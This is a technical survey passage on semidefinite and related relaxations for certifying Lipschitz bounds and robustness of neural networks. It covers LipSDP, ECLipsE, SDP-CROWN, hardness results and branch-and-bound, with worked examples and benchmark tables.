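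The claim of linear memory holds only for the search, not for the exact check. The check uses a standard eigendecomposition, which stores the whole matrix and takes time of order $n^3$. The matrix fills 0.8 gigabytes at 10,000 activations and 80 gigabytes at 100,000. The decomposition took 2 hours for the image generator, and Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that even a single decomposition may be infeasible for still larger models. They point to theorems that bound the Lanczos error with high probability, but a proof that relied on them would be very probable rather than certain.

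Rounding error also causes trouble, because the best certificate always lies at the edge of what is allowed. In the network for $|x|$, the optimal LipSDP matrix has eigenvalues 3, 0 and 0, and rounding can make a zero eigenvalue slightly negative, which is not allowed. Accepting a slightly looser bound avoids this. With $\lambda = 1.001$ and $\rho = 1.002$, all three eigenvalues are strictly positive, and the certified Lipschitz bound rises from 1 to about 1.001.

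Such a repair raises the bound of Dathathri and colleagues by more as the network grows, so precision that is ample for a small network can be useless for a very large one. Correcting a smallest eigenvalue of $-\eta$ adds $\eta$ to each of the $n+1$ numbers $\kappa_i$, which raises the bound by $(n+1)\eta/2$. If $\eta$ is $10^{-5}$, the bound rises by 0.05 at 10,000 activations and by 850 at 170 million.

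Commercial solvers add their own tolerances. Ueda and colleagues chose not to use MOSEK because its settings allow small violations of the constraints, possibly including negative eigenvalues, and because its code is not public. An optimum reported by such a solver is not a proof until someone recomputes the bound from the multipliers and allows for the error in the smallest eigenvalue.

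## How far does splitting the certificate by layer carry?

Most entries of the LipSDP matrix for a deep network are zero because each layer interacts only with itself and its neighbours, which makes the matrix block tridiagonal. For a network with an input and 49 hidden layers of equal width, only 148 of the matrix's 2,500 blocks can contain non-zero entries. A solver that treats the matrix as a single constraint makes little use of this structure. Several groups have used the structure to replace the one large constraint with many small ones.

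### An exact split into pairs of layers

For a network with two hidden layers, the LipSDP inequality has three rows of blocks. It holds exactly when some symmetric matrix $A$ satisfies

$$\begin{bmatrix} \rho I & -W_1^\top T_1 \\ -T_1 W_1 & A \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{bmatrix} 2T_1 - A & -W_2^\top T_2 \\ -T_2 W_2 & 2T_2 - W_3^\top W_3 \end{bmatrix} \succeq 0.$$

The easy direction is that the large matrix is positive semidefinite if both smaller ones are. Padding the smaller matrices with zeros and adding them gives the large matrix, and a sum of positive semidefinite matrices is positive semidefinite.

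The other direction follows from a theorem about graphs. The graph of a matrix has a point for each row and a line between two points if the corresponding entry can be non-zero. It is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours in the loop. A positive semidefinite matrix with a chordal graph always splits into positive semidefinite pieces, one for each clique. A clique here is a group of points that are all joined to each other, with no other point joined to all of them. In the LipSDP matrix, each clique consists of the rows for two neighbouring layers.

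*Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies this theorem to LipSDP and proves that the split program has the same optimum. For the paper's largest network, 50 layers deep and 50 neurons wide, the split replaces a matrix of about 2,450 rows with 49 matrices of at most 100 rows each.

In tests on 50 random networks with widths of 10 to 50 and depths of 5 to 50, the split program was much faster than the unsplit one beyond about 20 layers, but not necessarily at 10 layers or fewer. Splitting adds work because the solver must also find the matrices that link the pieces, such as $A$, so it saves time only when there are many pieces.

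One of Xue and colleagues' results no longer holds. They reported bounds that were tighter by a factor of ten or more when they raised a setting that adds multipliers for pairs of neurons, but these multipliers rely on the pair constraint that Pauli and colleagues disproved. In a note added after publication, Xue and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, only the version without pair multipliers certifies the Lipschitz constant.

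### Passing one matrix from layer to layer

The chordal split still produces one joint program, because neighbouring pieces share unknowns. *ECLipsE* breaks that program into separate ones that are solved in order from the network's input to its output.

The starting point is again exact. Divide the LipSDP inequality by $\rho$ and write $\Lambda_i = 2T_i/\rho$ for the rescaled multipliers. Eliminating the layers one at a time, as in Gaussian elimination, produces a sequence of matrices:

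$$M_0 = I, \qquad M_i = \Lambda_i - \tfrac14\,\Lambda_i W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top \Lambda_i.$$

Let $W_l$ be the last weight matrix. The large matrix has only positive eigenvalues exactly when every $M_i$ and the matrix $M_{l-1} - \tfrac1\rho W_l^\top W_l$ do too.

Each $M_i$ has a concrete meaning. If two inputs differ by $d$ and the outputs of layer $i$ then differ by $q_i$, the quadratic constraints imply that

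$$q_i^\top M_i\, q_i \le \|d\|^2.$$

The possible changes in layer $i$ therefore lie inside an ellipsoid that $M_i$ describes. This matrix has one row per neuron in the layer, and it is all that the next layer's calculation needs from the earlier layers. At the end, the smallest valid $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of $W_l M_{l-1}^{-1} W_l^\top$.

It remains to choose the multipliers. LipSDP chooses them all together. ECLipsE fixes $\Lambda_i$ using only $M_{i-1}$ and the weights on either side of the layer, by solving

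$$\text{maximise } c \quad\text{subject to}\quad M_i \succeq c\, W_{i+1}^\top W_{i+1}.$$

This constraint guarantees that the inputs to layer $i+1$ change by at most $\|d\|/\sqrt{c}$. The small program therefore finds the multipliers that give the best Lipschitz bound for the network up to that point. The constraint is quadratic in $\Lambda_i$, but a standard rearrangement turns it into a linear matrix inequality. For a layer of $m$ neurons, this inequality has about $2m$ rows and $m+1$ unknowns.

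With a single hidden layer, the small program is LipSDP itself. For the two-neuron network that computes $|x|$, it gives the exact value of 1.

With more layers, fixing the multipliers in order can loosen the bound. Consider a network whose second hidden layer receives $10|x_1|$ and $|x_2|$ and whose output layer returns only $|x_2|$. Its Lipschitz constant is 1, and LipSDP finds that value. The first small program minimises the largest possible change in the second layer's inputs, which comes from $10|x_1|$. Any bound between 1 and 10 for the $|x_2|$ part leaves this maximum unchanged, so the solver may return any of them. The later steps cannot correct a loose choice, so the final bound can be as high as 10.

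The loss was small in the published tests. On random networks where both methods finished, ECLipsE's bounds were within about 1% of LipSDP's.

### A formula in place of a program

ECLipsE-Fast, the second algorithm in *ECLipsE*, does not need a solver. It uses a single multiplier for the whole layer and ignores the next layer's weights. Let $\sigma_i$ be the largest eigenvalue of $W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top$. The multiplier is then

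$$\lambda_i = \frac{2}{\sigma_i}.$$

This choice makes the longest axis of the ellipsoid as short as possible. It also puts every eigenvalue of $M_i$ between $1/\sigma_i$ and $2/\sigma_i$. If all the eigenvalues were $1/\sigma_i$, the final bound would be the product of the layer norms. The ECLipsE-Fast bound is therefore never worse than that product, but each hidden layer can improve on it by a factor of at most $\sqrt2$.

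The network for $|x|$ reaches this limit. Its norm product is 2, and ECLipsE-Fast sets the multiplier $\lambda$ to 1 and certifies a bound of $\sqrt2$. Any $\lambda$ below 2 would have been valid and given a bound of $\sqrt{2/\lambda}$, so $\lambda = 1.9$ would have given about 1.03.

Syed and Hu use this freedom to derive a family of closed-form bounds from other valid choices of the LipSDP unknowns, with ECLipsE-Fast as a special case. Every member of the family is a valid bound, so a user can compute several and keep the smallest. In their experiments, the combined bounds improved on ECLipsE-Fast and still didn't require a semidefinite solver.

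### Measured times and bounds

The table gives results from *ECLipsE* for random ReLU networks with four inputs and one output, computed on a laptop with 12 processor cores. Each cell shows the bound as a fraction of the norm product, followed by the computing time. In cells marked "split", the network was too large for LipSDP, so the program cut it into sub-networks, bounded each one, and multiplied the bounds.

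| Layers | Width | LipSDP | ECLipsE | ECLipsE-Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 0.765; 303 s | 0.765; 28 s | 0.881; 0.05 s |
| 50 | 20 | 0.379; 83 s | 0.382; 17 s | 0.621; 0.006 s |
| 50 | 40 | 0.525; 499 s | 0.527; 28 s | 0.735; 0.04 s |
| 50 | 100 | over 15 min | 0.716; 102 s | 0.851; 0.1 s |
| 100 | 80 | over 15 min | 0.557; 157 s | 0.751; 0.1 s |
| 50 | 200 | 0.785; 23 min (split) | 0.773; 23 min | 0.884; 0.6 s |
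| 50 | 300 | over 30 min (split) | over 30 min | 0.897; 1.3 s |
| 50 | 1,000 | – | – | 0.912; 16 s |

Depth is no longer much of an obstacle. At width 80, going from 20 to 100 layers raised ECLipsE's running time roughly in proportion, from 28 to 157 seconds. At 50 layers and width 60, ECLipsE-Fast took 0.06 seconds, while the version of LipSDP that also has one multiplier per layer took 692. ECLipsE-Fast's bound was only 0.2% higher.

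The same tests included LipDiff, which solves the eigenvalue form of LipSDP with machine-learning software. It finished on all the 50-layer networks up to width 100, but its bounds were worse than the norm product, in one case by a factor of 2.6 million. The bounds are valid, but they are so loose that the search had evidently stopped far from the optimum.

### Why width remains expensive

Suppose a network has $n$ hidden layers of $m$ neurons each. *ECLipsE* gives the computational complexity as order $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth multiplies the computation by 16 for LipSDP but only doubles it for the other two. Doubling the width multiplies it by 16 for both LipSDP and ECLipsE.

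The split works because distant layers do not interact directly. It does not extend to the neurons within a layer, because a fully connected weight matrix links every neuron to every neuron in the next layer, so $M_i$ generally has no zeros that would let it be split further. ECLipsE-Fast avoids the semidefinite program but still must invert an $m \times m$ matrix for each layer, which takes on the order of $m^3$ operations.

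The paper describes ECLipsE's running time as growing linearly with width, but its measurements support this only up to a width of about 100. At 50 layers, increasing the width from 100 to 200 neurons multiplied the running time by 13.5, close to the predicted 16. At that rate, a 50-layer network with a width of 1,000 would take about ten days.

The certificate also improves less on the norm product as networks get wider. For 50-layer networks, ECLipsE-Fast's bound rose from 62% of the norm product at width 20 to 91% at width 1,000, and ECLipsE's rose from 38% at width 20 to 77% at width 200. So in wide random networks, these methods improve only modestly on the norm product, which requires only the norm of each layer. Trained networks may behave differently. The paper tested four, all MNIST classifiers with three layers of 100 to 400 neurons, and the semidefinite methods gave very similar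 bounds on all four. There is no comparable test on deep trained networks.

Convolutional layers do have internal structure to use, but ECLipsE, like LipSDP, has to unroll them into very wide layers. Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer avoided the unrolling, first for one-dimensional convolutions in 2023 and then for a wide range of architectures in 2024. They describe a convolution as a dynamical system, a filter that moves along the signal and stores the last few values it has passed. One matrix inequality for the filter covers every position, so its size depends on the number of channels and the length of the filter, not the size of the image. The layers form a chain of these systems, and the calculation passes a matrix from each layer to the next.

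This does not help with fully connected layers, which have no repeated filter. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* tested the 2024 method, under the name GLipSDP, on fully connected networks. GLipSDP's bounds were among the tightest, and its running time grew linearly with depth. But on networks of 30 to 70 layers, with a limit of one hour per network, it failed at every width above 60.

### Narrower slopes in a small region

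*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* finds a narrower range of slopes for each neuron by considering only a ball of inputs with centre $\hat x$ and radius $r$.

The slope ranges can be computed from the matrices already passed between layers. Each diagonal entry of $W_i M_{i-1}^{-1} W_i^\top$ is the square of a Lipschitz bound for the input to one neuron in layer $i$. Multiplying that bound by $r$ limits how far the input can move from its value at $\hat x$. If the resulting interval excludes zero, it fixes the slope of a ReLU neuron, and for tanh it narrows the range of slopes. The program then uses these ranges to choose the layer's multipliers and compute the next matrix. This is not circular, because the first layer's intervals follow from its weights alone.

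The effect can be very large in small regions. For one random network with 30 layers of 128 neurons, the norm product was $3.07 \times 10^{10}$. The gradient norm at the centre of the ball, which is a lower limit on the true constant for the ball, was only 0.0015. As the radius shrank from 5 to 1/3,125, the certified bound fell to about this limit, so it was almost exact. The bound from the most accurate variant, which has a multiplier for every neuron, dropped sharply at a radius of 1/25. With one multiplier per layer, the sharp drop came at a radius of 1/125.

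The advantage disappears for large regions, where the local bound approaches the global one. A classifier's certified radius also cannot exceed $r$. On an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 128 neurons, trained to keep its derivatives small, the average certified radius was 6.14 times the average radius from the norm product. This gain is useful but far smaller than the gains on the deep random networks, and the user has to repeat the calculation for every image.

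### One semidefinite multiplier per layer

Bound propagation also works through a network layer by layer and scales to much larger networks than LipSDP does. It replaces each activation function with linear upper and lower bounds, treating every neuron separately. This works well when an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount, because the permitted inputs then form a box and each coordinate can move independently. It works poorly when the total Euclidean size of the change is limited, because the permitted inputs then form a ball and a large change in one coordinate leaves less room for the others.

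*SDP-CROWN* (Chiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) corrected this weakness with a small amount of semidefinite programming. It keeps the slopes from bound propagation and recalculates only the constant term.

Take the function

$$f(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i), \qquad n = 10{,}000,$$

on the unit ball, and look for a lower bound. Ordinary bound propagation first encloses the ball in the box where every $x_i$ lies between $-1$ and $1$. On that interval, the best straight line below $-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ is $-\tfrac12 x_i - \tfrac12$. Adding up 10,000 such lines gives

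$$f(x) \ge -\tfrac12 \sum_i x_i - 5{,}000.$$

On the unit ball, the linear part is at least $-50$, so the final bound is $-5{,}050$. The constant of 5,000 is so large because the line has to remain valid at the corners of the box, which are at distance 100 from the centre, although the ball has radius 1.

The theorem of Chiu and colleagues gives a different constant. For a ball of radius $r$ centred at zero, any coefficients $c_i$, any slopes $g_i$ and any multiplier $\lambda > 0$,

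$$\sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i g_i x_i - \tfrac12\Big(\lambda r^2 + \tfrac1\lambda \|\phi\|^2\Big), \qquad \phi_i = \min(c_i - g_i,\; g_i,\; 0).$$

They derive it from a semidefinite relaxation in which $\lambda$ is the multiplier for the condition $\|x\|^2 \le r^2$. For a ball centred at zero, it is also easy to prove by hand. Checking positive and negative $x_i$ separately shows that

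$$c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - g_i x_i \ge \phi_i |x_i|.$$

Since $(\lambda|x_i| + \phi_i)^2$ is never negative, $\phi_i|x_i| \ge -\tfrac12(\lambda x_i^2 + \phi_i^2/\lambda)$. Adding these inequalities and using $\|x\|^2 \le r^2$ gives the theorem.

In the example, $c_i = -1$, $g_i = -\tfrac12$ and $r = 1$, so every $\phi_i$ equals $-\tfrac12$ and $\|\phi\| = 50$. The best multiplier is $\lambda = \|\phi\|/r = 50$, which makes the constant $-\tfrac12(50 + 50) = -50$. Adding the linear part gives a bound of $-100$. The bound is exact because $f(x) = -100$ when every $x_i$ is 0.01.

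For a ball centred at another point $\hat x$, $r^2$ becomes $r^2 - \|\hat x\|^2$ in the theorem. The slope $g_i$ becomes $g_i + \lambda \hat x_i$ both times it appears in the formula for $\phi_i$.

Each layer therefore adds one unknown, whereas a full semidefinite relaxation has about $n^2$ unknowns for a layer of $n$ neurons. The program adjusts $\lambda$ and the slopes together by gradient steps. The search can stop at any step and still give a valid bound, as it can with the multipliers of Dathathri and colleagues.

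The constant can improve by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$, which is 100 in the example. The proof that the constant is the best possible covers a single ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. For other centres and deeper networks, Chiu and colleagues rely on experiments.

### Results on image classifiers

The largest network Chiu and colleagues tested, ConvLarge, classifies CIFAR-10 images and has six convolutional and three fully connected layers, with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters. They added their bound to α-CROWN, a bound-propagation program that adjusts its slopes by gradient steps. Certified accuracy rose from 2.5% to 63.5%, and average time per image rose from 47 to 73 seconds on one V100 GPU. An attack put the upper limit on certified accuracy at 72.5%.

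They also compared it with more elaborate bound-propagation programs, which split uncertain ReLUs into cases and, in some versions, add constraints. The table gives certified accuracy on the first 200 test images, and its fourth column shows the best of these programs. The radius is the Euclidean size of the perturbation.

| Network and radius | Limit from attack | SDP-CROWN | Best with case splitting | α-CROWN | Norm product | LipSDP |
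|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST, 1.0 | 54% | 32.5% | 41% | 1.5% | 29% | 30.5% |
| ConvSmall, MNIST, 0.3 | 84.5% | 81.5% | 19.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 78.5% |
| CNN-B, CIFAR-10, 24/255 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 3% | 0% | 33% | – |
| ConvLarge, CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 72.5% | 63.5% | 6% | 2.5% | 47.5% | – |

The norm product did far better than ordinary bound propagation on the convolutional networks, although it took only about a second to compute for ConvLarge and could then be reused for every image. The worked example suggests why. The function's Lipschitz constant there is 100, so the norm product also gives the exact bound of $-100$. The norm product accounts for the shape of the ball, while bound propagation accounts for which neurons are switched on near a particular image. SDP-CROWN is the only one of the three that accounts for both, which probably explains its 16-point lead over the norm product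 on ConvLarge.

LipSDP improved on the norm product by only about one point on the two MNIST networks, and it could not run on ConvLarge. The training partly explains the small difference. Chiu and colleagues retrained all the networks to keep the bound on their global Lipschitz constant small, because the certificates would otherwise have been too weak to compare meaningfully. The 63.5% therefore comes from a network trained with certification in mind, and a network of the same size with ordinary training might well yield much less.

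The perturbations on ConvLarge were also very small, with a Euclidean radius of 8/255, or about 0.031. An attacker who spreads that change evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image can alter each by less than 0.0006, about a seventh of one brightness step. In their 2020 experiments, Dathathri and colleagues used perturbations of 2/255 per pixel, which allowed a Euclidean change of up to 0.43. SDP-CROWN handled a network with more than three times as many activations as theirs, but it certified a much weaker property.

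A comparison with a full semidefinite relaxation is possible only on the small MLP. Chiu and Zhang's 2023 low-rank solver certified 53% of the images, almost all of the 54% for which the attack found no adversarial example, and took about 18 minutes per image. SDP-CROWN certified 32.5% and took 2.5 seconds per image. On that network, using a single multiplier per layer made the relaxation much looser than the full program.

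## Is there a limit in principle to how tight these bounds can be?

On the small fully connected network in that comparison, the full semidefinite relaxation certified almost every image on which the attack had failed. Two kinds of results show that no relaxation can do this quickly for every network. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no fast method is exact for all networks unless P = NP. Researchers have also built specific networks on which whole families of relaxations fail. Both results concern worst cases, so they don't determine how tight the bounds are for networks produced by ordinary training.

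### Exact verification is NP-complete

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether some permitted input makes a ReLU network produce an unsafe output is NP-complete. If such an input exists, it is a short proof that anyone can check by running the network. NP is the class of problems whose yes answers have short, easily checked proofs like this one. Because the problem is NP-complete, a fast algorithm for it would also solve every other problem in NP quickly.

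A network with a single hidden layer is enough to see why. Let each input $x_j$ lie between 0 and 1, where 1 stands for true and 0 for false, and take a logical formula with $m$ clauses such as "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or not $x_3$". The expression

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}\big(1 - x_1 - x_2 - (1 - x_3)\big)$$

equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The expression $x_j - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_j - 1)$ is the distance from $x_j$ to the nearer of 0 and 1. Let the network add up the clause expressions and subtract all these distances. Its output reaches $m$ exactly when some choice of true and false satisfies every clause, and deciding whether such a choice exists is a classic NP-complete problem.

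A relaxation that was exact on every network and solvable in polynomial time would therefore prove that P = NP, which few computer scientists expect. If NP also differs from its complementary class coNP, as most complexity theorists believe, then some safe networks have no short proof of safety, semidefinite or otherwise.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that even approximating a network's maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard for networks with as few as one hidden layer. Computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is also NP-hard for these networks, and approximating it is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers. The paper also gives strong evidence that the difficulty persists for networks with few inputs, because the running time of an exact method probably has to grow as a power of the network's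 size, and that power increases with the number of inputs.

These theorems describe how the hardest cases behave as networks grow. They do not imply that a trained image classifier is hard to verify, since it need not resemble an encoded logic formula. But if a method works well on trained networks, the theorems imply that it must depend on some property those networks share.

### Two identical neurons

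Looseness can appear in a network far too small to be hard. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x + b_2).$$

If the biases are equal, the two neurons cancel. The function is constant and its Lipschitz constant is 0. With a multiplier $\lambda$ for both neurons, the LipSDP inequality requires that

$$\lambda(q_1 + q_2 - d)^2 + (\rho - \lambda)d^2 + (\lambda - 1)(q_1 - q_2)^2 \ge 0$$

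for all $d$, $q_1$ and $q_2$. The smallest admissible $\rho$ is 1, at $\lambda = 1$, so LipSDP returns a bound of 1. Separate multipliers do not help, because the differences $d = q_1 = 1$ and $q_2 = 0$ satisfy both quadratic constraints and already force $\rho \ge 1$.

LipSDP takes differences, which cancels the biases, so they do not appear in the inequality. The same certificate must therefore cover $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, whose slope is 1 between $-1$ and 0. The bound is exact for that network. Because the two networks have the same weights, no method that uses only the weights can certify a bound below 1 for either network.

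LipSDP's bound for the sign-flipped network discussed earlier was loose because it also had to hold for a different activation function. Here the activation function is ReLU throughout, and the bound is loose because LipSDP doesn't use the biases. The ratio between the bound and the true constant is infinite, so no general theorem can guarantee that LipSDP's bound is within a fixed factor of the true constant.

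A local certificate with narrower slope ranges can bring the bound close to 0 only if the ball of inputs excludes the point where both neurons switch on. Otherwise, the bound is still 1.

### From linear to completely positive programs

Relaxations that bound the output over a given set of inputs do use the biases, and they form a sequence of increasing tightness. The same network, with both biases at zero and $x$ between $-1$ and 1, shows how they differ. The task is to bound $t_1 - t_2$, where $t_1$ and $t_2$ are the outputs of the two neurons. The true difference is always 0.

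A linear program replaces each ReLU with the smallest triangle that contains its graph. The triangle allows $t_1$ to be as large as $(x+1)/2$ and $t_2$ to be as small as $\max(0, x)$. The difference $t_1 - t_2$ can be largest at $x = 0$, where it reaches 1/2, so the linear program's bound is 1/2.

The semidefinite relaxation of 2018 gives the same answer here. Its unknown matrix $P$ stands for the products of all pairs from the list $1, x, t_1, t_2$, and the following choice satisfies every condition:

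$$P = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & \tfrac12 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

This matrix is the average of two cases. In one, $x = 1$, $t_1 = 1$ and $t_2 = 0$, which is impossible because the second neuron should also output 1. In the other, $x = -1$ and both outputs are 0. The relaxation enforces $t_2 \ge x$ only on average, and $x$ averages 0, so the relaxation doesn't rule out the impossible case.

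The doubly non-negative relaxation removes it. Since $t_1$ and $t_2 - x$ are both non-negative, so is their product, but in the matrix above that product is $0 - \tfrac12$. With conditions of this kind the bound becomes exact. The ReLU equation gives $t_1^2 = t_1 x$, and $t_1 x \le t_1 t_2$ because $t_1(t_2 - x) \ge 0$. In the same way, $t_2^2 \le t_1 t_2$. Hence

$$(t_1 - t_2)^2 = t_1^2 + t_2^2 - 2t_1 t_2 \le 0,$$

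and the two outputs must be equal.

The last programs in the sequence are completely positive programs, which require $P$ to be a sum of matrices $vv^\top$ in which every vector $v$ has only non-negative entries. *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* (2022) proves that this formulation is exact for ReLU networks, and that removing any of its constraints misrepresents the network's computation. The program is convex but intractable, since even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. According to Zhang and colleagues, the difficulty comes from the condition on the matrix rather than from branching, as it does in an exact search by cases.

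| Formulation | Condition on the products | Bound on $t_1 - t_2$ | Polynomial time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | none | 0.5 | yes |
| Semidefinite | no negative eigenvalue | 0.5 | yes |
| Doubly non-negative | also no negative entry | 0 | yes |
| Completely positive | sum of $vv^\top$ with $v \ge 0$ | 0 | no, unless P = NP |

Moving from a linear to a semidefinite relaxation doesn't tighten the bound in this example, but it often does when neurons share several inputs. For instance, the true maximum of $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ with both inputs between $-1$ and 1 is 2. The triangles give a bound of 3, while the semidefinite relaxation gives $1 + \sqrt2$, or about 2.41. The semidefinite bound is tighter because requiring the matrix to have no negative eigenvalues prevents $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ from both reaching their largest size at once.

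An infinite series of larger semidefinite programs, based on sums of squares, lies between the doubly non-negative and completely positive programs. *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification* (Azuma, Kim and Yamashita, 2026) describes a related series that uses polynomials of increasing degree. Under mild conditions, the bounds from this related series converge to the exact value as the order rises, but the programs grow very fast. With 1,000 variables, the main matrix has 1,001 rows at order 1 and 501,501 at order 2.

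### Relaxations that treat neurons singly or in groups

Bound propagation and linear programming usually relax each neuron separately. Hadi Salman and colleagues argued in 2019 that even the best such methods leave a gap between the computed bound and the true value on general ReLU networks. Later work showed that some of this gap arises because each neuron's relaxation uses too little information.

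A small test case is the maximum of two numbers $x_1$ and $x_2$ between 0 and 1, which equals $x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and never exceeds 1. The triangle relaxation uses only the range of $x_1 - x_2$, which is $-1$ to 1, and gives an upper bound of 1.5. A relaxation that treats $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate inputs can use $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) \le 1 - x_2$, which gives a bound of exactly 1. According to *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020), the advantage of this kind of relaxation over the triangle can grow in proportion to a neuron's number of inputs, and the relaxation can still be solved in polynomial time.

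Relaxing whole groups of neurons together tightens the bounds further but does not make them exact for every network. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, proved this with a network that has two inputs between $-1$ and 1. Its first layer computes

$$u_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad u_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5),$$

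and the rest of the network computes $|u_1 - 1| + |u_2 - 1|$. The input $(-1,-1)$ leads to $u = (2,0)$, and $(-1,1)$ leads to $u = (0,2)$. No input leads to the midpoint $(1,1)$, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ can both be positive only if their sum is at most 1. The smallest possible output is therefore 1. But any convex set that contains $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$ also contains $(1,1)$, where the output is 0. A method that passes only a convex set from one layer to the next cannot certify a lower bound above 0, however much computation it spends on each layer. Multiplying the output weights by a large number makes the error as large as desired.

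Constraints that span several layers do not close the gap either, unless they span the whole network. Mao and colleagues insert layers that pass their values on unchanged, until the two halves of the example are too far apart for any one constraint to connect them. If constraints can span only a fixed fraction of the layers, the gap can be arbitrarily large for some networks, however close that fraction is to 100%.

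The theorem covers linear constraints on groups of adjacent layers, and its proof does not assume P ≠ NP. It does not cover a semidefinite program that links all the layers at once. The argument that such a program must leave a gap for some networks relies on NP-completeness, and it does not show which networks these are.

### Cases where the relaxation is exact

The semidefinite relaxation is exact when its best matrix has the form $zz^\top$ for a single vector $z$, because $z$ then describes real activations of the network. A few theorems guarantee this in advance. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025) proved that DeepSDP, a semidefinite program that bounds a network's outputs over a set of inputs, is exact for a single neuron under a condition on the midpoint of the input range. The result extends to a layer of many neurons if each input has its own range and the weight matrix is diagonal, because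 each neuron then has its own input and the problem splits into single-neuron problems.

In July 2026 Azuma and colleagues allowed neurons to share some inputs. They consider only neurons that could be either on or off within the input ranges. If each of these neurons shares inputs with at most one other, a relaxation of order 2 is exact under two further conditions. The shared inputs must affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, up to scale, and each neuron's unshared inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are.

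Their earlier cases also include inputs from an ellipsoid, such as a ball. The follow-up paper needs this result only for single neurons, and it cannot hold for every one-layer network. For example, six ReLU neurons can compute $|w_1^\top x| + |w_2^\top x| + |w_3^\top x|$, where $w_1, w_2, w_3$ are unit vectors in the plane at angles of 0, 60 and 120 degrees. The maximum on the unit disc is 2, but the semidefinite relaxation gives at least $3/\sqrt2$, about 2.12, because it can treat $x$ as if it pointed in all directions equally and give each term the value $1/\sqrt2$. The exact bound of Chiu and colleagues for a ball centred at zero avoids this problem because it starts at the ReLU layer, where each neuron has its own coordinate.

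In a fully connected layer, by contrast, the neurons normally all share the same inputs. The known conditions for exactness therefore exclude ordinary trained networks, even those with one hidden layer. But these conditions are only sufficient, so a relaxation may still be exact or nearly exact where they fail, as happened in the tests of the doubly non-negative solver on tiny random networks.

### What branching adds and how much work it takes

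Branch-and-bound instead closes the gap by splitting the problem into cases, computing a relaxed bound for each, and splitting again wherever the bound is inconclusive. In the network with two identical neurons, one split at $x = 0$ is enough, because both neurons output $x$ for positive inputs and zero for negative ones. Even the linear relaxation then gives exactly 0 in each case.

*Towards Optimal Branching of Linear and Semidefinite Relaxations* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2025) analyses how to split the input set. Splitting reduces the error of both relaxations, and a suitable finite partition removes the linear relaxation's error completely. That partition can have a huge number of parts, so the paper also looks for the best coarse one. Finding the coarse split that minimises the actual error is NP-hard, so the paper instead minimises a worst-case estimate of the error, which gives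 a simple formula for a network with one hidden layer.

For the semidefinite relaxation, they measure how far the best matrix is from the form $zz^\top$ and choose splits that reduce the worst case of this measure. An earlier version of the work, *Partition-Based Convex Relaxations for Certifying the Robustness of ReLU Neural Networks* (Anderson, Ma and colleagues, 2021), shows that equal slices are the best way to divide the inputs along a given direction. The 2021 experiments used small classifiers of iris flowers. By 2025 the team had added classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and breast-cancer diagnosis, and branching significantly raised the share of certified test samples. Their extension to many layers performed about as well as earlier leading heuristics on large benchmarks, but it branches on the linear relaxation, not the semidefinite one.

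Lan, Brueckner and Lomuscio tightened a semidefinite relaxation with extra linear constraints, combined it with branching, and proved that the combination can reduce the gap to zero. But $k$ undecided neurons can produce $2^k$ cases, and each case needs its own semidefinite program. Splitting on ten neurons can turn one program into 1,024. At three hours each, the longest time that Dathathri and colleagues reported for a convolutional network, these would take 128 days on a single processor.

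A tighter relaxation can reduce the number of cases. Mao and colleagues compared two exact procedures, one that relaxes each neuron separately and one that uses the tightest possible relaxation of each whole layer. The layer-wise procedure never needs more cases in the worst order of splitting, and on one family of examples it needs exponentially fewer. However, this comparison doesn't count the computation each case requires. To keep that computation low, most practical verifiers combine many splits with fast bound propagation. But on the convolutional networks in the SDP-CROWN tests, verifiers of this kind certified far fewer images than SDP-CROWN did without splitting.

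### Does worst-case looseness make the method useless at scale?

These theorems do not rule out useful semidefinite bounds for large networks. To certify a classifier's answer, a bound only has to show that every wrong class scores lower than the right one, so it does not have to be exact. If every wrong class trails by at least 1.1 for every permitted perturbation, a relaxation that overestimates their scores by 0.8 still proves the answer safe. Certification therefore depends on how the relaxation gap compares with the network's margin, and the theorems do not cover typical margins.

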